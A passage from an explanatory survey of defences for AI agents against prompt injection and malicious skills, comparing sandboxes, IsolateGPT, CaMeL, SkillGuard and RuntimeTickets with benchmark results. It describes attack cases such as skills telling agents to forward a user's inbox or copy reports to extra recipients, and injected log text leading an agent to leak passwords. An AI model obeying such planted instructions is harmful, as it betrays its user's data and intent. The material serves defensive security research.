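| OpenClaw's tool sandbox | Commands that the agent runs, including skill scripts, but not native plugins | No |
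| OpenClaw's Gateway in Docker | Native plugins, though they still share the Gateway's process | No |

A person who installs Claude Code or OpenClaw on a laptop with the default settings therefore gets none of this protection. The defaults were probably chosen for convenience. Anthropic lists common tools that fail inside its sandbox, including Docker and most database clients.

Isolation can also fail when sandboxes share files. Docker's product for agents gives each agent a small virtual machine, but by default the sandboxes share a read-only store of skills. Docker warns that if the user gives one sandbox write access, it can change the skills that the others load. A malicious skill in that sandbox might then reach agents in the others, even if every virtual machine works as intended.

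### IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT*, presented by Wu and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2025, isolates what the model reads as well as the code that add-ons run. It gives each add-on its own process, memory and instance of the language model, so the tools' texts no longer share one context. Each of these isolated units is called a *spoke*, and a trusted program called the *hub* connects the spokes to the user and to each other.

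Suppose the user asks the agent to email a report that is in their cloud storage:

1. A language model in the hub plans the task. It chooses the email add-on and notes that the storage add-on may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data it needs.
3. The model in the email spoke works out that it needs a file. The spoke asks the hub for this function, without learning which add-on provides it.
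4. The hub returns the format that the request and the reply must have.
5. The spoke sends its request. The hub compares it with the original plan and asks the user to approve it, with a warning if the plan did not include it.
6. The hub passes the request to the storage spoke and, again with the user's consent, returns the reply.
7. The email spoke asks for approval before it sends the message, because sending can't be undone.

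Ordinary code handles all messages between the hub and spokes, so no text can make it skip a step. Each spoke also runs as a separate process with reduced privileges. Linux filters limit the requests it can make to the kernel, and its network traffic can go only to the add-on's own web domain.

Wu and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4 on 1,598 attacks, in which one add-on tried to take control of another, steal its data or steal data from the system. They also built a version without isolation for comparison, against which 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the rest failed because GPT-4 recognised them.

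With isolation, an attack could succeed only if the user approved it. A permission request appeared in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning. The researchers assumed that users would refuse a request with a warning, but they did not test this on people. Users who approve requests out of habit would get less protection. The tests also don't show how often the hub would warn about harmless requests.

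In one case study that did not depend on the user's choice, the agent compared two ride services' fares. A malicious add-on contained an instruction to add $10 to its competitor's fare. The attack worked without isolation. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the model in the malicious add-on's spoke, which never handled the competitor's fare.

Both versions completed the benchmark tasks equally well, but isolation made the agent slower:

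| Kind of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No add-ons | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One add-on | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several add-ons | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several add-ons that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

The delay was under 30% for about three quarters of the requests. It was much longer when several add-ons had to work together, largely because each spoke's model makes its own plan. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The researchers measured these times with an old model and an unoptimised prototype, so newer systems would probably be faster. But they approved all permission requests automatically, so the times exclude how long a user would take to decide.

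IsolateGPT doesn't try to prevent attacks within a single add-on. If a malicious email misleads the model in the email spoke, that model can still try to misuse the email account, although the user has to approve each message it sends. The design is meant to stop the attack from spreading to the storage add-on.

Wu and colleagues published their code and worked with LlamaIndex, an agent framework, to offer the design as a package. *ACE* (2025), by researchers at Northeastern University, later identified a weakness in the design. The hub's planner reads the descriptions of all the add-ons, so a malicious description can influence the plan that the hub later uses to judge requests. Wu and colleagues had assumed that someone would vet these descriptions. The paper's own system, also called ACE, first outlines the plan using only trusted information, then matches its steps to the installed add-ons.

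The sandboxes in Claude Code and OpenClaw provide less isolation than this. They restrict what code can do, but a tool's description and results still reach a model whose context may also include text from other tools.

### Add-ons that don't declare their needs

Giesecke & Devrient could give each driver a single permission because each had one known job. Android also requires apps to list the permissions they request, so a reviewer could see if an SD card driver requested access to the phone's contacts.

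A skill doesn't have to declare what access it needs. As Li and colleagues point out, this means nobody can check whether its sandbox is strict enough. The user has to guess which files and websites to allow.

If the user guesses at the rules and makes them too strict, the skill stops working. People then tend to loosen them, as Java developers did when they granted every permission because they couldn't work out which ones their code needed. The user could also run the skill for a while and allow only what it used, but a malicious skill might do nothing harmful during that time.

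Even a declaration may be too vague to help. In another of the case studies by Wu and colleagues, a travel add-on asked for "personal" information. Without isolation, the model gave it details of the user's heart surgery, which the user had shared earlier to make a doctor's appointment. No add-on was malicious, but the request didn't specify which information a flight booking required. IsolateGPT asked the user's permission before sharing the data.

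### Text from isolated code

A sandbox limits what an add-on's process can do directly, but the add-on still has to return results to be useful. A weather server confined to a container can still put a misleading instruction in its forecast. If the model follows that instruction, the container can't block the resulting action, because the runtime that carries it out is outside the container.

The smartcard service passes the driver's reply to the app that asked for it and doesn't interpret the reply as instructions, so isolating the driver removed most of its influence over the service's permissions. An agent's model, however, chooses its next action based on what it reads, so an isolated tool server can still influence how the runtime uses the user's email account.

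## Limiting the authority behind each tool call

An agent can misuse access it is supposed to have, such as access to the user's email, even when the add-on is sandboxed and has a valid signature. The remaining option is to limit how the agent uses that access.

In Hardy's remedy, the right to act came with the request, and an agent could work similarly. If a user says "send the report to Dana", the runtime could give the agent permission to send that report to Dana and do nothing else. Ordinary code would then check each tool call the model requests against that permission. This check wouldn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which most models in AgentTrap failed to do.

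However, a plain-language request has to be translated into a list of rights. CaMeL has a model turn the request into a program before the agent reads any outside data. SkillGuard uses a list of permissions for each skill, and RuntimeTickets writes a short set of rules for each task.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

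1. A *planning model* reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. The planning model never sees the channel's contents.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the channel's messages to a second, *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
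4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a *policy* examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm.

A message in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it could make the quarantined model return the wrong address. A policy can prevent this by blocking anything sent to an address that came from an untrusted source. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the label check prevents.

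CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels that describe a value. Unlike capabilities in Hardy's sense, they don't grant the right to use a resource. They are closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues recommend.

CaMeL treats the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also counts tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could mislead the planning model. Like the other general defences that Qu and colleagues assessed, CaMeL doesn't restrict what a malicious notes server does with its own code.

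Skills fit this design poorly. If the planning model reads a skill's instructions, the skill's author can influence the plan as much as the user can. If only the quarantined model reads them, the skill can't direct the work, which is what users install it to do.

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in email, chat, banking and travel with attacks hidden in tool results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that in a run on the full benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack.

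Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off. Some attacked runs didn't finish, so the table counts only those that did:

| Model | Policies | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
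| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |

The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but prevented almost half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. Their benefit may look small because about two thirds of the attacks needed a step that the user's task would never include, and separating the models was generally enough to stop those. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would probably choose an attack that uses only steps the task could include, where the policies matter more.

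Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on five models in multi-agent systems. It reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all of these fixed attacks without CaMeL. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction, so CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend from one agent to another.

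On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any output. CaMeL needed an added description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper reports two successful injections. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document instructed, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's designers don't count this among the attacks it is meant to stop. The other was arguably a scoring error, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text.

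Garby and colleagues also found that the interpreter sometimes loses track of a value's label, which could let secret information leak. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is complete, and its designers acknowledge that it needs one.

### SkillGuard

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to skills. Each skill has a *manifest* that lists the kinds of action it needs, such as reading files or posting data to the web. The paper calls these "capabilities", though they are closer to Android permissions than to Hardy's capabilities. The manifest specifies whether to allow each one, deny it or ask the user, and it can add limits such as "only in the project folder".

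When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the skill's permissions to the session. Before each tool call, it works out which permission the call needs and checks whether the session has it. A shell command can do many things, so SkillGuard relies on a language model to read the command and any scripts it uses and judge which permissions they need.

The manifest has to be trustworthy. In the tests, two of the researchers wrote the manifests after reading the original, harmless skills. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a malicious author wrote the manifest and requested every permission the attack needed.

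The test set contained 50 skills from the Skill-Inject benchmark, each with a harmless version and two malicious ones. In one malicious version the added instruction blended in with the rest of the skill, and in the other it was obvious. The attack success rates were:

| Agent | Blended in, without SkillGuard | Blended in, with SkillGuard | Obvious, without SkillGuard | Obvious, with SkillGuard |
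|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% | 54% | 56% | 36% |
| Codex CLI | 24% | 6% | 48% | 14% |
| Claude Code | 4% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| All three | 35.3% | 20.7% | 36.7% | 18.0% |

Task success fell from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole loss was in Codex CLI, where success fell from 97.6% to 78.0%, probably because some manifests lacked permissions that the agent needed.

The researchers automatically approved every request for a declared permission, so careful users might stop more attacks. But many of the attacks needed no extra permission. In one, an email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outsider. The skill already had permission to send email, and SkillGuard couldn't distinguish the forwarded messages from ones the user wanted to send. In another, a document skill changed politically sensitive words in a file it was allowed to edit.

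Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to particular sites or addresses. This would help with the forwarded inbox, but the permissions would still be set for the skill rather than for each task. A skill that may email anyone in the company could still send today's report to the wrong colleague.

### RuntimeTickets

Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, start from the idea that a malicious skill can make the agent a confused deputy. They assume the attacker can write anything in the skill, including its scripts, and they check whatever the agent tries to send over the network. A run has five steps:

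1. The *host*, here the system that runs the agent, sets the terms of the task: who should receive the result, how to recognise a valid result, and how many times the agent may send it. It also has a general list of permitted receivers.
2. A language model reads these terms and the skill's instructions and proposes a *ticket*, a set of rules for this task.
3. Ordinary code checks that the ticket permits nothing beyond the general list. It also tests that the ticket allows the intended delivery and refuses several wrong ones, and then fixes the ticket for the whole run.
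4. The agent works in a container whose network traffic passes through a gate, apart from its connection to the language model. The gate compares each attempted send with the ticket.
5. Afterwards, the user can see which rule led to each refusal.

Let *s* be the task's recipient and *L* the number of sends it allows. For an attempted send *e*, let *r*(*e*) be its recipient, *x*(*e*) its content and *n*(*e*) the amount it adds to the count, and let *N* be the amount the gate has already allowed. The gate forwards *e* only if

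- **Recipient:** *r*(*e*) = *s*
- **Valid:** *x*(*e*) passes the host's check for this task's result
- **Sum:** *N* + *n*(*e*) ≤ *L*.

If the gate can't determine whether a condition is met, it doesn't let the send proceed. Text in the skill may influence the proposed ticket, but the ticket can only narrow what the host already permits. The text can't change the rules once the run has started.

The gate also covers a skill's scripts. If a script opens its own network connection, the gate detects that connection, while a check on tool calls examines only the command that started the script. This matters because a malicious script can use inherited authority without misleading the model.

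The researchers built 60 pairs of malicious and harmless skills from existing collections. They ran the pairs in which the harm was an outgoing send and an agent had attempted it in a trial without a defence. These are the results for OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, another agent runtime, each with two models:

| Defence | Attack runs in which a harmful send got through | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
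| None | 27.5% | 0% |
| A fixed list of permitted receivers | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% |

Harmless skills delivered their result in 68.4% of runs with RuntimeTickets and 66.7% without any defence, so the gate did not noticeably interfere with them. In a smaller test on Claude Code, harmful sends got through in 22.2% of attack runs with SkillGuard and in none with RuntimeTickets. SkillGuard ran in a mode that approved every action it would normally have asked the user about.

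There were few runs, so the true rate of blocked harmless runs could be as high as 9.2%. The advantage over the fixed list was no longer statistically clear when the comparison used pairs of skills instead of runs (*p* = 0.06).

The tasks were also unusually well suited to this method. The researchers specified the recipient and the test for a valid result, so the language model didn't have to derive either from an ordinary request. The agent sent its result unencrypted so that the gate could read it, but most real services use encryption. The gate also checks only what leaves the machine, so it wouldn't stop a skill from deleting the user's files.

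### One report, two recipients

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a finished report to Dana, and the agent uses a skill for formatting reports. The skill includes an instruction to send the report to Lee as well. Dana and Lee both work at the user's company and are on the general list of permitted recipients. The ticket for this task names Dana as the recipient, requires a valid report and allows one send.

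The agent attempts four sends in this order:

| Attempted send | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report to Lee | Refuse | The ticket gives no right to send anything to Lee |
| The report to Dana | Allow | All three conditions hold |
| The user's contact list to Dana | Refuse | It is not a valid report |
| A second copy of the report to Dana | Refuse | The agent has used its one send |

The gate can refuse the first send by comparing its destination with the recipient the user chose, regardless of who wrote the instruction or whether the author meant any harm. Even if Lee keeps the company's archive and the skill's author meant well, the gate still refuses, because that author has no authority to decide who receives the user's report. If the user wants Lee to have a copy, the user can say so, and the host can issue a new ticket.

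Dana's address has to come from a source the skill can't change. If the user gives only a first name, something has to look up the address, and the check would be of little use if the agent took it from a document that an outsider could edit.

The gate also has to read the actual recipient. In the tests, Gao and colleagues identified each receiver by its network host. But emails to Dana and Lee may go through the same mail server, so a gate for email would have to read the address inside the request.

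A fixed list would allow the send to Lee, and so would SkillGuard, unless the manifest limited the skill to particular addresses. With CaMeL, the outcome depends on which model reads the skill. If the planning model reads it and adds Lee to the program, Lee's address looks like part of a trusted plan. If the address instead comes from a document that the program reads, its label shows that source, and a policy can refuse the send.

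### Users approve prompts without reading them

Asking the user before each send might be simpler, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers each received a prompt for a dangerous command during a coding session. According to the website Hyrax, only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) noticed and blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This also casts doubt on the assumption in the IsolateGPT tests that users would refuse any request that came with a warning.

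To address this, Anthropic has another model review the calls. That model caught 89% of the same commands, many more than the testers did, but the review still relies on a model's judgement, and an attacker may find wording that it accepts.

Per-task rights let the runtime ask the user less often. The user consented to sending Dana the report by requesting it, so the runtime needs to ask only about Lee. A rare question about a specific person is probably easier to answer well than the fiftieth question about a shell command. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that they read plans carefully. That may be true, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

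### Rules are hard to write

Each tool in CaMeL needs its own policies, which Qu and colleagues argue becomes impractical when users can choose from large numbers of third-party skills. CaMeL also checks a policy only when the agent is about to make a call, so it can miss a mistake in the plan until late in the run. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a long security investigation ends by disconnecting a computer, which requires approval. If the plan omits the approval, it fails only at the last step. Their extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, finds such mistakes by checking the whole plan before it runs.

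Permissions defined by kind of action are easier to standardise. Pan and colleagues identified 1,408 uses of files, websites and other resources in 1,260 skills, and their categories covered all but one. But broad categories are also why SkillGuard couldn't stop the inbox from being forwarded.

RuntimeTickets offers a partial solution by letting a model write the detailed rules while ordinary code ensures that those rules only narrow the host's permissions. A badly written ticket might block useful work, but it can't give a skill more than the host permits. Someone still has to write the host's list and the test for a valid result. A test for a valid payment could be fairly simple, but a valid report is much harder to define.

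### Some tasks can't be specified in advance

If a user asks an agent to "deal with the messages that came in overnight", nobody knows which actions this requires until the agent has read the messages. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper that Willison (2025) discusses under the same title, works within this limit by proposing designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for better security.

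Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, argues that nobody can list every authorised action for a task in ordinary language, and proposes that a second model judge whether each call fits the task. The judges in Ge's tests caught 93.0–98.5% of calls caused by injected or poisoned text, and the more balanced judges caught 75–94% of calls from malicious plugins. The best judge that ran locally blocked roughly 10–20% of harmless calls. If one call in a hundred were an attack, more than three quarters of that judge's alarms would be false. Ge didn't test attackers who adapt to the judge.

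Garby and colleagues keep the rules in ordinary code but allow exceptions. In their system, the planning model can decide in advance that the program may act on a particular piece of untrusted data, for example when the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were the same attack, which replaced the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to follow.

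This seems a reasonable compromise for mostly predictable tasks. The agent could first read and summarise the overnight messages, then ask for the rights it needs. The user would have to make more decisions, but each would be about a specific action.

### An allowed action can still do harm

Qu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. Text in a log file leads the agent to include passwords in the report. The recipient is correct and there is only one email, so RuntimeTickets would stop the email only if the test for a valid report detected the passwords. CaMeL's labels could do better because they can record that the passwords came from a private file that the teammate may not read.

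No check in these designs would detect an inaccurate report. If a document leads the model to conclude that a failing project is going well, the agent may send Dana the report the user asked for with that error in it. Qu and colleagues consider this kind of manipulation much harder to prevent, because the system can't withhold the document from an agent that has to read it to form a judgement.

Per-task rights still limit the damage. The misleading report goes only to Dana, who may know enough about the project to question it. For a payment, limiting the amount and the recipient would cap the loss.
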